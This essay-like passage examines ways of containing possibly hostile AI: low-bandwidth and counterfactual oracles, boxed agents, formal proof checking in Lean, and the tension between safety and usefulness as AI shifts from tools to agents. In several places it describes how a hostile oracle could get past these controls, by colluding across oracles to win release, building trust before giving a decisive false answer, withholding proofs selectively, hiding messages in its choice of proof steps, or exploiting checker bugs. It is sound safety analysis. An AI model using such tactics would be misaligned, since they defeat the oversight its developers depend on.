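When a counterfactual oracle erases an answer, it has already done the computation, even though nobody sees the result. The computation has used electricity, and the hardware may have interfered with nearby equipment. Restricting what the screen can show does not reduce these causal effects, so engineers would have to use power limits, shielding and inspection. A monitor that reads the oracle's activations also has causal effects. Erasing the answer prevents those only if the builders also erase the activations, or at least control who can read them.

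Suffering in a simulation and the wrong that Basu describes would both be moral harms that need no effect on the outside world. Erasing the answer would not prevent either. To avoid mind crime, developers would have to restrict what the machine computes, which could make its answers less accurate. To avoid wronging people by prediction, they might have to stop it from drawing some conclusions that its evidence supports.

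## Narrow channels and answers that can be checked

If training fails and an oracle is hostile, people can still use it and limit the damage by allowing only very short answers, or by accepting only answers they can check without trusting the oracle.

### Choosing from a short list

The counterfactual oracle removes the reward for a manipulative message, while the low-bandwidth oracle prevents the message by restricting the AI to a short list of permitted answers. In the most extreme version that Armstrong and O'Rourke describe, the oracle can say only "yes" or "no." For more general questions, they suggest estimating the length of the shortest dangerous message and permitting only shorter ones. This estimate would be largely guesswork, so a cautious designer would set the limit well below it.

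Engineers measure a choice like this in bits. With one bit you can choose between two options, and with n bits you can choose among 2ⁿ, so ten bits are enough to pick one of 1,024 companies.

Picking a company is in fact one of Armstrong and O'Rourke's examples. The oracle names the company whose shares it expects to do best over the next week, people act on the answer, and at the end of the week the developers rank all the companies by how their shares did. The reward is

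R = (N − r) / (N − 1),

where N is the number of companies and r is the rank of the one the oracle named. The best company earns 1 and the worst earns 0. Out of 101 companies, the eleventh best would earn 0.9.

People read this oracle's answer before the result is known, so naming a company can push up its share price. A short list doesn't prevent that. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions whose best answer would be the same if the oracle had said nothing. The worst questions are those where naming an unlikely outcome makes it likely.

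The design can also handle questions that have no obvious right answer, such as which of several research projects to fund. The funders could fund the oracle's choice and another project picked at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out. Their judgement can be entirely subjective, which gives the oracle a reason to pick whatever will impress them. But it can do little harm that way if all the projects on the list are sensible.

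### Why the reward must end with each question

Armstrong and O'Rourke call it crucial that the oracle care only about the reward for its next answer. An oracle that cared about later rewards could give a series of individually harmless answers that are dangerous together. A user could also get a long message out of "yes" and "no" answers. To get a computer program, the user could ask "Is the first bit 1?", then ask about the second bit, and so on. A program of 1,000 characters would take about 8,000 questions. Hardly anyone would do this by accident, but somebody who wanted a forbidden program could do it on purpose, so the number of questions needs a limit as well as each answer.

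Using several oracles creates the same problem. Suppose the designers are confident that any 5-bit message is safe, but their question has 1,024 possible answers. They might ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the last five. But the two halves make a 10-bit message, and nobody has shown that 10-bit messages are safe. If people can score the halves only after joining them, the oracles can collude by each supplying half of a message that gets them both released.

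The designers can avoid this by checking the first half, rewarding the first oracle and shutting it down before they consult the second. This works only for questions that split into parts people can check separately. It would not work for a password, because people cannot check half a password by entering it.

### A limit on the damage

A simple calculation shows how much protection a short answer gives. Suppose engineers draw up 2ⁿ candidate designs without the oracle's help, and each design has a chance e of causing a disaster. A hostile oracle that knew exactly which designs were disastrous would pick one of those if the list had any. The chance that the list has at least one is no greater than the sum of the separate chances, so

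risk ≤ 2ⁿ × e.

If e is one in a billion, the limits are as follows.

| Bits in the answer | Candidates on the list | Highest possible risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 in a billion |
| 10 | 1,024 | About 1 in a million |
| 20 | About a million | About 1 in 1,000 |
| 30 | About 1.07 billion | No guarantee |

At 30 bits the formula gives a number above 1, so it puts no limit on the risk. If the dangers were independent, a list that long would contain a disastrous design about two-thirds of the time.

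The same arithmetic explains the warning about joining answers. Two oracles that each choose from 32 options have 64 options between them, so the risk is at most 64e if answers can be dangerous only individually. If two answers can be dangerous in combination, there are 1,024 possible pairs to consider.

The calculation assumes that the oracle did not write the list of candidates. If it did, their risk is no longer a matter of chance, and the limit means nothing. The calculation also assumes that the oracle communicates only through its choice. An oracle that could answer at any of 1,000 moments could convey about ten extra bits, so the designers should release every answer at a fixed time. The list should also include refusing to answer, since that is another option.

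### What counting bits leaves out

Restricting an oracle to one bit limits its choice of answers, but a great deal can still depend on which answer it gives. A false "yes" when asked whether enemy missiles are on their way could start a war. A government might also use a one-bit answer to choose between two policies. If each policy has a 10% chance of ending in disaster, a hostile answer could raise the risk to 20%. One bit can at most double the average risk of the two options, but that limit is reassuring only if the risk was already tiny.

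An oracle could also make its later answers more influential by earning trust first. It might answer yes-or-no questions correctly for years, until people stopped checking, and then give one false answer when it mattered most. That answer would still be only one bit, but by then people would be trusting the oracle with decisions they wouldn't have given it at first, and those decisions would involve more dangerous options.

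Designers can make this harder by fixing all the questions in advance, so that no answer influences the next question, and by resetting the oracle after each one. A reset may not remove the oracle's motive, though. If it cared about the distant future, it could work out, without remembering anything, that a correct answer today would help a later copy of itself. Armstrong and O'Rourke's condition on rewards therefore matters as much as the length of the list.

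### An agent in a sealed room

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes an agent whose safety depends on that condition about rewards and hardly at all on short answers. The "boxed myopic" agent runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and rewards. Pressing the button to open the door ends the episode before the door moves and sets any remaining rewards to zero. The agent tries to maximise only the current episode's reward. It can't affect the world outside until the operator leaves, and by then its rewards are settled, so power outside the room would not increase them.

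The agent also has to believe this. It might suspect that its real reward is a number in the computer's memory, and that it could trick the operator into having someone change that number later. Cohen and colleagues therefore make the agent prefer theories of the world that need little memory during an episode, reasoning that keeping track of events outside the room should take extra memory. They prove that if this preference is strong enough, the agent will very probably settle on a theory in which outside events cannot affect its reward.

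The proof makes demanding assumptions. One is that the true theory of the world is among those the agent considers. This makes the design impossible to run, because the agent would have to simulate the entire world and many alternatives to it. Another is that every accurate theory that gives the agent a reason to meddle outside needs more memory than the truth does. To support this second assumption, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, compared successful programs on ten simulated control tasks. They found that larger tasks tended to go with larger neural networks, which they present only as preliminary evidence. The guarantee also covers only the agent's eventual behavior, and they offer only informal reasons for optimism about its early life.

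Inside the room, the agent still acts to maximize its reward, which favors convincing answers whether or not they are correct. Cohen and colleagues do not consider this dangerous, because operators can learn from a bad answer and use a later episode to ask for the best argument against a new answer. That seems right about plots to seize power, but the operator carries each answer out of the room, and a convincing mistake about a drug would harm patients even though the agent gained nothing from it.

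### How a proof checker works

For some questions, people can have a simple program judge the answer instead of relying on what the operator finds convincing. A proof checker, for example, is a small trusted program that verifies every step of a formal mathematical proof. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, explains that a formal proof is one that has been checked exhaustively, in practice by a computer, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. A formal proof must include the steps that ordinary published proofs leave for a trained reader to fill in.

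Lean is the most popular system of this kind among mathematicians. It treats a statement as a type, like "whole number" or "piece of text" in a programming language, and a proof as an object of that type. A proof of "A implies B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B.

A proof that every multiple of 4 is even can be written as a function. To prove that a number is a multiple of 4, we supply a whole number k and show that 4 × k equals the number. To prove that a number is even, we supply a whole number and show that doubling it gives the number. The function takes k and returns 2k. For 12, it takes 3 and returns 6. The checker confirms that the function takes and returns the right types of object, and it does the same for every step of the proof until only the axioms are left.

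In Lean, a component called the kernel checks proofs, regardless of who wrote them or why. LambdaClass' *The hitchhiker's guide to reading Lean 4 theorems* explains that the kernel would reject an invalid proof even if all the software that helps to produce proofs were full of bugs. So if the kernel accepted a proof written by a hostile AI, the theorem would still be true as long as the kernel worked correctly.

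Writing formal proofs used to be slow. According to Hales, the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work and came to 500,000 lines. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that AI had written a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

### The provability oracle

Yudkowsky wrote a dialogue in which he imagined an oracle built around a proof checker. Alice wants to build an AI that only answers questions, and Bob keeps finding ways it could do harm. She puts it in a sealed chamber on the Moon with only a radio link, and he points out that the currents in its transistors affect the radio waves. She surrounds it with three layers of simulation, limits its answers to a few bits and fixes when they come out. She then suggests asking it which of two policies would better protect the world from dangerous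 AI. Bob replies that if its goals are wrong, it could use even that answer to steer the future towards a hostile AI.

Finally, Alice proposes that the machine only try to prove theorems that people have chosen in advance, using the Zermelo–Fraenkel axioms of set theory. Its proofs would go to a checker that displays 0 or 1, and thermite would then destroy the checker. Bob agrees that this might work but says it is now useless. Alice objects that they could find out whether the Riemann hypothesis has a proof, and Bob asks how that would save the world.

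Alice answers that the machine could take mathematics further than people would in two hundred years. Bob says that in his own field, the mathematics of safe AI, most of the work is thinking of the right theorem, so the machine would have advanced the field by perhaps a month. Alice then asks whether the machine could suggest theorems too. Bob replies that this would widen the channel again, and he worries that the machine would hide a trap in its designs for future AI.

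Bob may concede slightly too much about safety. People can rely on a 1 because it means the checker received a valid proof, but a 0 means only that it did not, and the machine may have found a proof and withheld it. If the machine can prove ten of the theorems on a list, it can choose which of them to reveal in 1,024 ways, which gives it ten bits of choice even though it cannot state a falsehood. Mathematicians who always work on whatever the machine has just settled would let it direct their research. They could avoid this by deciding in advance what they will ask, or by giving the same theorems to a different AI.

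### The Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines

An AI that was not confined to a box has since settled Alice's example, the Riemann hypothesis. Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859. It states that every point where the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, equals zero lies on one line, apart from some that mathematicians call trivial. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) explains that this gives the best possible limit on how far the number of primes up to a given size can differ from its expected value.

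Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis on 20 November 2026 that he had found with Claude, the company's model. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean and also covered a more general version of the hypothesis. He published no paper with it. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that the written versions were more than 250,000 pages long.

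The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the statement and the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, holds nearly 300,000 theorems. The communities answered four questions in their certification, but each answer still required readers to trust something.

| Question | What the communities did | What people still had to trust |
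|---|---|---|
| Does the formal statement express the Riemann hypothesis? | Used the version already in Mathlib, which experts had examined | The experts' reading of it |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof | Their computers and software |
| Does the code prove that statement? | Two programs compared its theorem with a separate file containing only the statement | The two programs |
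| Is the proof valid? | Lean's kernel and several independent checkers accepted it | That the checkers share no error and that the axioms are consistent |

They ran the checkers on an inert export, a file that lists the proof's steps as data. This matters because compiling Lean code can run programs hidden in it. An AI that could not get a false theorem past the kernel might still damage the computer of the person checking its proof.

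Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes a separate check at the University of Waterloo. All 175,187 files compiled, the theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms, and a second, independently written kernel checked about 1.5 million definitions and intermediate results without finding an error. Rubinstein used Claude to help run the check, but readers don't have to trust the result, because the scripts are public and anyone can repeat it. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, also working with Claude, posted a shorter version of the proof, which six kernels accepted. It has about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length.

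Lean is based on type theory, not the exact axioms Alice chose, but Hales points to work from 1997 showing how to translate between set theory and a close relative of Lean's system. Mathematicians who trust ordinary set theory, plus some assumptions about very large infinite sets, have little reason to doubt Lean's logic.

Errors in the checking software are a more practical concern. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a short run of bugs found in Lean's kernel and other checkers in 2026, after AI models became very good at finding them. Some people worried that an AI might exploit such a bug instead of writing the proof they had asked for. Breitner had not seen an AI try this without being told to, but he built a new checker, con-leche, partly in response. It comes with a formal proof that it never accepts a proof of a false statement, provided set theory is sound. Con-leche was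 used to check Alpöge's proof.

Such precautions become necessary when the prover is hostile. A flaw too obscure for honest mathematicians to run into is still dangerous if a capable machine is searching for it. Using several checkers helps because the machine would have to find one false proof that they all accept.

Alice's box would have displayed only a 1, but mathematicians also want to know why the hypothesis is true. Rubinstein drafted a 265-page guide with the help of several AI models, and it still rests on thirteen unproved hypotheses. Studying the proof for its ideas reopens the wide channel that Alice wanted to close. Nothing in this proof looks sinister, but a checker that examines only the logic would not detect a message hidden in the choice of steps.

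### Proving the wrong statement

A checker confirms that a proof fits its formal statement, but people have to confirm that the statement is the one they meant. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard shows how easily this can go wrong in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his blog, Xena. His example is a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that for natural numbers a, b and c, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is at least 3. This version is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and a, b and c could all be 0. That mistake would do little harm, since nobody could prove the statement. A different mistake could make a hard theorem trivial to prove, and the checker would accept the proof.

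The formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis is short and uses only definitions that experts had already examined. It was also in Mathlib before the proof existed, so neither Alpöge nor Claude could adjust it to suit their argument. Other statements are much harder to inspect. Buzzard reports that formally stating the Hodge conjecture took more than 10,000 lines of code on top of Mathlib. The classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of all finite groups, depended on about 5,600 lines of crucial code in a library that AI had written. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked all the definitions.

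Readers can also assume that a certificate covers more than it does. In October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of AI-written mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. In about 38 of those, Xena notes, the code did not state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI had never claimed that it did. Torres describes another gap, which Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. The Lean proof did not match the written one, so checking the Lean proof did not show whether the written argument was sound.

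### Questions without a checker

*Asking the Right Question* (2026) argues that with formal checking, people only have to confirm that the formal statement is the intended theorem. Most questions people want to ask an oracle have no formal statement to confirm. For example, nobody can derive from axioms whether a drug will help a patient. A machine could prove something about a mathematical model of the drug, but doctors would still need trials to find out whether the model was right. It is even harder to prove that one policy is better than another, because people disagree about what "better" means.

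Computer programs fall somewhere in between. A developer can write down what a program must do and ask an AI for both the program and a proof that it meets those requirements. If she asks for a program that sorts names but requires only that the result be in alphabetical order, a program that deletes every name meets the requirement, because an empty list is never out of order. She can fix this by adding that no name may disappear. For a hospital's records system, though, she could never be sure that she had listed every requirement. A reader's comment on *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* describes the general problem as a gap between what someone wants, what they say they want and what somebody else writes in Lean.

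A true answer that has been checked can also do harm. If someone asks for the two prime factors of a large number, anyone can check the answer by multiplying them. There is only one right answer, so the AI has no choice about what to say. But many websites rely on such numbers to protect passwords and payments, and a thief who learned the factors could get past that protection. Checking protects the person who asks from the AI, but it doesn't stop that person from using the answer to harm others.

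Yudkowsky, whose character Bob had doubted that settling the Riemann hypothesis would save the world, saw the proof as a warning. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a comment in which he argues that the same methods should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test," and that this unfortunately includes making better AI. This is plausible, because a reliable test gives developers a reliable score to train on. If he is right, AI will improve fastest at tasks where people can check its work, and some of those improvements will go into systems that also answer questions nobody can check.

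## Whether an AI made harmless is also made useless

A proof checker protects mathematicians from a hostile prover, but most of what people want from an AI is not a mathematical proof. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think every attempt to confine a powerful AI similarly limits its usefulness. In *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, another part of their book's online supplement, they point out that builders could easily stop an AI from affecting the world by burying its computers in a dozen metres of concrete and letting nobody near them. The result would be "safe, but useless," because an AI that cannot affect the world cannot do useful things such as curing cancer.

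Their argument has two premises and a conclusion.

1. An AI is useful only through its effects on the world.
2. Any channel wide enough for large good effects is also wide enough for large bad ones.
3. So a restriction that removes the danger also removes the benefit.

Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with an AI that may talk to only one person, Alice. For the AI to produce miraculous technology through her, she would have to do many things she doesn't understand, so the AI would be acting in the world through her. The argument doesn't depend on the AI tricking Alice, as people often assume, because she would be following its instructions willingly. Yudkowsky and Soares do think it probably could trick her.

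Arbital says the central difficulty of boxing is finding a channel that is both safe and important. In *Relevant limited AI*, Yudkowsky and alexei describe the open problem of finding an AI that is much safer because of its limits but can still do something useful enough to prevent a catastrophe. Calling the problem open is more cautious than saying that making an AI safe must also make it useless.

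### How useful an AI has to be

It is hard to deny that an AI is useful only through its effects. Even a proof that nobody applies changes what mathematicians believe. But a small effect can be valuable, and people who call a restricted AI useless often hold it to a very high standard.

Yudkowsky explains his standard in *AGI Ruin*, published by MIRI (formerly the Singularity Institute, the charity that Karnofsky criticised). He expects that about two years after one developer can build an AI capable of destroying the world, five others will be able to as well. He counts an AI as useful only if it can stop them, which he calls a pivotal use. Being harmless is not enough, he argues, since a sponge is harmless too. To show how much power stopping them would take, he gives the example of destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips that AI runs on, though he does not recommend it.

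By this standard, a cure for malaria would be useless because it would not stop anyone from building a dangerous AI. That makes sense if disaster is close and nearly certain, since the people the cure saved would soon die anyway. Someone who thinks the danger is smaller or further away has good reason to consider the cure useful.

AlphaFold 2, a Google DeepMind program that takes in a protein's sequence and predicts its structure, is about as restricted as an AI can be. Biologists have found it so valuable that two of its developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. A computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis would likewise be a major achievement for mathematics, though it would not stop anyone from building a dangerous AI.

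Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *What if AI companies only deploy their AIs for non-dangerous actions?* that a narrow AI is usually less important than a general one. Computers overtook people at chess in the 1990s with little effect on the economy, whereas ChatGPT made people expect great changes because it could do so many things. This is a fair description of the general pattern, but it suggests that restrictions reduce an AI's usefulness by degrees rather than eliminate it.

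The computer scientists Rina Panigrahy and Vatsal Sharan proved that one kind of caution limits what an AI can do. They call a system accurate if it never makes a false claim, though it may decline to answer, and they define trust as the assumption that it is accurate. Under their definitions, an accurate and trusted system must fail at some problems that a person can easily and provably solve, though it could still be very good at the rest.

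### Separating good effects from bad ones

The premise about channels is easier to doubt. A text box that can display the recipe for a cure can also display the recipe for a poison, but the people reading it may be able to accept the cure and reject the poison.

Suppose chemists have a list of 1,000 molecules that might treat a lung disease. Ten of them would work, and the chemists can afford to test 50. If they choose at random, they will find an average of 0.5 working molecules. If an oracle ranks the list and puts eight of the ten in the top 50, they will find eight, or sixteen times as many. A hostile oracle could put the most poisonous molecules first. The chemists would then waste their money, but tests on cells and animals would expose most of the poisons before a patient took one. A ranking can therefore provide a large benefit if the oracle is helpful and do much less harm if it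 is hostile.

Small trials and delays also help, as they do with an AI's plans. People could compare answers from separately built AIs, although Yudkowsky warns that very capable systems might cooperate against the people comparing them. People could also refuse any plan they don't understand. These precautions all take time or reject some good answers, so they make the AI less useful without making it useless.

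Yudkowsky argues that humans could not check any output powerful enough to save the world. In reply, *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI* proposes keeping a hostile AI in a box and giving it only problems with an exact mathematical statement. Some of these, such as factoring a large number, have answers that are easy to check. Interactive proofs extend checking to harder problems by having the checker ask a series of unpredictable questions that a liar would probably get wrong.

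A colour-blind man could use the same method to test a friend's claim that two balls have different colours. He hides the balls behind his back, swaps them or doesn't, then shows them to her again and asks whether he swapped them. If the balls look identical to her, she can only guess, and her chance of being right 20 times in a row is about one in a million. So if she is right all 20 times, he can be confident that she is telling the truth without seeing the colours himself.

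This works only if someone can state the question precisely. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that "I am safe to use" is not a mathematical statement. They argue that anyone who could turn it into one would understand intelligence so well that they could probably design a safe AI without the proof.

### Inventions that nobody understands

The safe-but-useless argument is strongest when the benefit comes from an invention that people could neither design nor understand. Yudkowsky's example is an air conditioner in the thirteenth century. People shown a correct design would not understand why the air came out cold, because the machine depends on laws of physics they didn't know.

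If they built it, they could feel the cold air, but they would have no reason to check whether the pipes were leaking a harmful gas. Testing an invention for the effect people want does not reveal effects that nobody has thought of, and a hostile designer would choose those. Alice is in this position with her miraculous technology. The chemists are much better off, because they wrote the list of molecules themselves and know a lot about how molecules poison people.

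Restricting how people use an AI also doesn't restrict what it can do. Yudkowsky and Soares recall that senior figures in AI once suggested a persuasive system that would only talk to politicians, to convince them to ban dangerous AI. They reply that persuading wary world leaders would take a detailed understanding of people, which the AI could also use to escape its operators' control. They compare it to a system that learns to drive red cars and can then drive blue ones too. Their argument seems right about persuasion but less convincing about AlphaFold, whose skill with proteins does not enable it to hold a conversation.

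They also accuse some proposals of being a shell game, in which people imagine an AI that does one narrow thing when they discuss the danger, but one with hardly any limits when they discuss the benefits. The warning is useful, and the remedy is to judge the danger and the benefits of the same design. The oracle that ranks molecules avoids this problem because nobody expects it to do more than speed up the search for drugs.

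### Why advisers tend to become agents

Even if a restricted AI is useful, customers may prefer one that does more. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the pseudonymous essayist Gwern predicted that AIs confined to giving advice would lose out to AIs that act. One reason is that people want results. A driver, for example, wants good directions only as a means of reaching a destination.

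Another reason is speed. Suppose a job takes an AI nine hours and a human reviewer one hour. If the AI becomes a hundred times faster, the job takes about 65 minutes, 60 of them spent on the review. Making the AI faster still could save only five more minutes, while removing the reviewer would save an hour. So the faster the AI gets, the more a company gains by removing the person. Gwern notes that firms trading shares at high speed cannot have many people in the process, which makes it hard for anyone to step in when something goes wrong. One such firm, Knight Capital, lost more than $400 million in about 45 minutes in 2012.

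Human reviewers may also stop adding anything useful. In the 1990s, chess players who teamed up with computers chose most of the moves themselves and used the computer to catch blunders. By about 2007, Gwern writes, games were increasingly decided by the humans' own mistakes, including clicking on the wrong thing. But in chess, winning is the only goal. A doctor who reviews an oracle's advice may notice something that the oracle's score leaves out, such as the patient's preference not to have the treatment.

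Gwern also claims that acting makes an AI better even at answering questions. A robot arm that moves at random will almost never pick anything up, so a record of random movements teaches a system very little about gripping. An agent can instead try something, improve on its best attempt and try again. The Go program AlphaGo began by predicting human players' moves and became superhuman by playing against itself. Gwern adds that an agent can always choose only to answer, so with enough data to learn when not to act, it should do at least as well as a tool.

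However, many of the actions Gwern describes happen entirely inside a computer, such as choosing which examples to study and deciding how long to work on a problem. AlphaGo's practice games also took place on a simulated board. Developers could allow all of this in a system that only answers questions. Gwern's argument is stronger when learning requires experiments in the outside world, because a predictor that learns from fixed records, like LawZero's, would depend on people to run them.

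Early language models also seemed to count against Gwern. They learned mainly by predicting existing text, and they could translate, explain and write code without pursuing goals of their own for long. Some people looking back on the debate thought both sides had been wrong, because these models were far more general than the defenders of tools had expected and far less like agents than the critics had expected. On this view, most of the intelligence comes from prediction, and developers can decide whether to add agency. Gwern drew a different lesson from GPT-3, an early OpenAI model that could imitate agents well just by learning to predict text.

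*LLMs as a planning overhang* suggests that if tools are useful and agents are dangerous, governments might restrict agents and encourage tools, but it predicts that people will build agents anyway. Good tools might then make matters worse, because the first powerful agents would have planning ability ready to use.

### How far people had moved to agents by 2026

*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) compares the use of OpenAI's ChatGPT, which mostly holds conversations, with the use of its Codex, an agent that can edit files and run commands. The number of weekly Codex users grew more than fivefold between January and June 2026. The table covers people who used either product in the four weeks to 11 June.

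| Group | Share who used Codex | Codex's share of the text produced |
|---|---|---|
| People with personal accounts | Under 1% | 16.5% |
| People with accounts through an organisation | 17.3% | 63.3% |
| OpenAI's own staff | Nearly all | 99.8% |

The last column is much higher partly because agents write far more than chatbots do. Among engineers at outside organisations, Codex produced 88.3% of all the text, but only 26.8% of the text for the average engineer. For the average user in a legal team, the share was 1.9%. The division between the products isn't exact, since about a fifth of ChatGPT's turns used an outside tool and about two-fifths of Codex's used none.

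People have also been giving agents longer jobs. In December 2025, 2.1% of Codex users with personal accounts made at least one request that an AI model estimated would take an experienced person eight hours or more. By May 2026, the share was 25.6%. Office workers have begun using agents too. In June, Axios' *Office workers drive OpenAI's Codex growth* (2026) reported that knowledge workers made up about a fifth of Codex's users and that their numbers were growing more than three times as fast as developers'.

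OpenAI's staff are the best evidence for Gwern's prediction, because they can use as much AI as they like. In functions such as legal and recruiting, Codex produced almost none of the text in January, about 20% by early April and about 75% within another month. But OpenAI makes Codex and ran training sessions to encourage staff to use it. Johnston and colleagues were also all OpenAI employees or contractors.

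Many people still want advice, especially in private life. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) found that asking for information remains the most common use of personal ChatGPT accounts outside work, while people at work are more than twice as likely to have it produce something. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) found that explanations and guidance were the main result of 28% of conversations in Claude's chat and Cowork products. How much people delegate also depends on the product. A typical blog post took 13 rounds of discussion in chat and Cowork, but only one instruction in Claude Code.

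In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) asked 289 American adults how much of various everyday tasks they would want an AI to do if it could do them completely. They chose the whole task in 15% of cases, none of it in 16%, and part of it in the rest. They were most eager to hand over communication and travel, and most reluctant about mental health, where 32% of answers were "none." The respondents were unusually enthusiastic about AI, so other people might want to delegate less.

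Wheeler and colleagues describe the general preference as bounded autonomy, meaning that the AI does much of the work while people stay involved or keep the final say. Their figures are better evidence that people want to stay involved than that they want the final say. When people described how they wanted the AI to work, two-thirds asked for some kind of help or collaboration, but only 8.8% explicitly asked to review, approve or override what it did.

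People may ask for more control when an action is hard to undo. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), 20 students using an agent for everyday tasks let it find files and make plans freely but wanted to confirm emails before it sent them. According to the AI newsletter Latent Space, an Anthropic analysis of millions of interactions found that a person seemed to be involved in about 73% of agents' tool calls and that only 0.8% of the calls seemed irreversible, which would still be 8,000 in every million.

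Gwern was therefore right that people would move toward agents, most clearly at work. But in the summer of 2026 people still used AIs for advice too, and chose between the two task by task.

### Whether a restriction can survive competition

Yudkowsky and Soares recall sceptics telling them fifteen years ago that nobody would be foolish enough to give a powerful AI much freedom. Developers now connect their AIs to the internet, let them run code and give them access to people's email, because this makes the products more profitable. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if one company held back, the future would belong to "a more reckless actor." This problem gets worse as the number of developers grows. If ten developers could each build a dangerous AI, and each independently had a 90% chance of keeping to a restriction, the chance that all ten would do so would be 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

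That calculation matters for harms that a single developer could inflict on everyone, but most harms are not of this kind. A hospital that has a doctor review its oracle's answers before they reach patients protects those patients even if every other hospital drops the review. A restriction against harms like these can work without being universal, as long as the people who adopt it can bear its drawbacks.

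Laws can remove the competitive disadvantage of requiring human approval. If every hospital must have a qualified person approve each prescription, no hospital can gain an advantage by leaving that person out. Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters could slow or even stop the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to adopt them to remain. He also cites an opposing view, Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), which argues that narrow tools will win economically despite the advantages of agency.

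Customers may want limits too, since they suffer when an agent deletes their files or emails the wrong person. Even OpenAI, which sells agents, advises companies in *From assistance to execution* (2026) to use agents with clear permissions and human review. Anthropic made Claude Fable 5 less useful by blocking almost all biology questions. These examples show that companies will accept some loss of usefulness, but not that they would accept a loss large enough to put them out of business.

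A restriction that allows some autonomy may last longer than one that requires approval for everything. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts that people cannot approve every action of an agent that takes many steps. It recommends stricter oversight for actions that are risky or hard to reverse, and looser oversight once an agent has proved reliable. This would preserve much of an agent's speed, but an agent could earn trust on easy tasks and then fail, or deliberately cause harm, on a hard one.

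Competition can also weaken a restriction that formally stays in place. A bank might still require a person to approve each transaction but give that person so many that nobody reads them. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) points out that if approval is a formality, the agent has more autonomy than the policy says. It suggests measuring how long reviewers take and how often they reject something. To test whether reviewers notice mistakes, it suggests adding proposals with deliberate errors and blocking them before they take effect. A regulator could require such tests, which would make it harder for a company to save money by reviewing transactions in name only.

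Neither careful customers nor one country's laws would be enough to protect against an AI that could harm everyone. Yudkowsky and alexei doubt that humanity can indefinitely restrict itself to building one kind of AI. Yudkowsky and Soares grant that a worldwide regime allowing only AIs that produce proofs for a checker might work, but they say all of the protection would then come from the regime, not the AI.

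They are right about what would prevent the disaster, but the AI could still make the regime easier to accept. A treaty that banned all powerful AI would remove the danger but require governments to give up new medicines too. A treaty that allowed narrow systems with checkable answers would require them to give up less, but it would be harder to enforce. Because a short program can turn an adviser into an agent, inspectors would have to monitor what people do with their models as well as which models they build.
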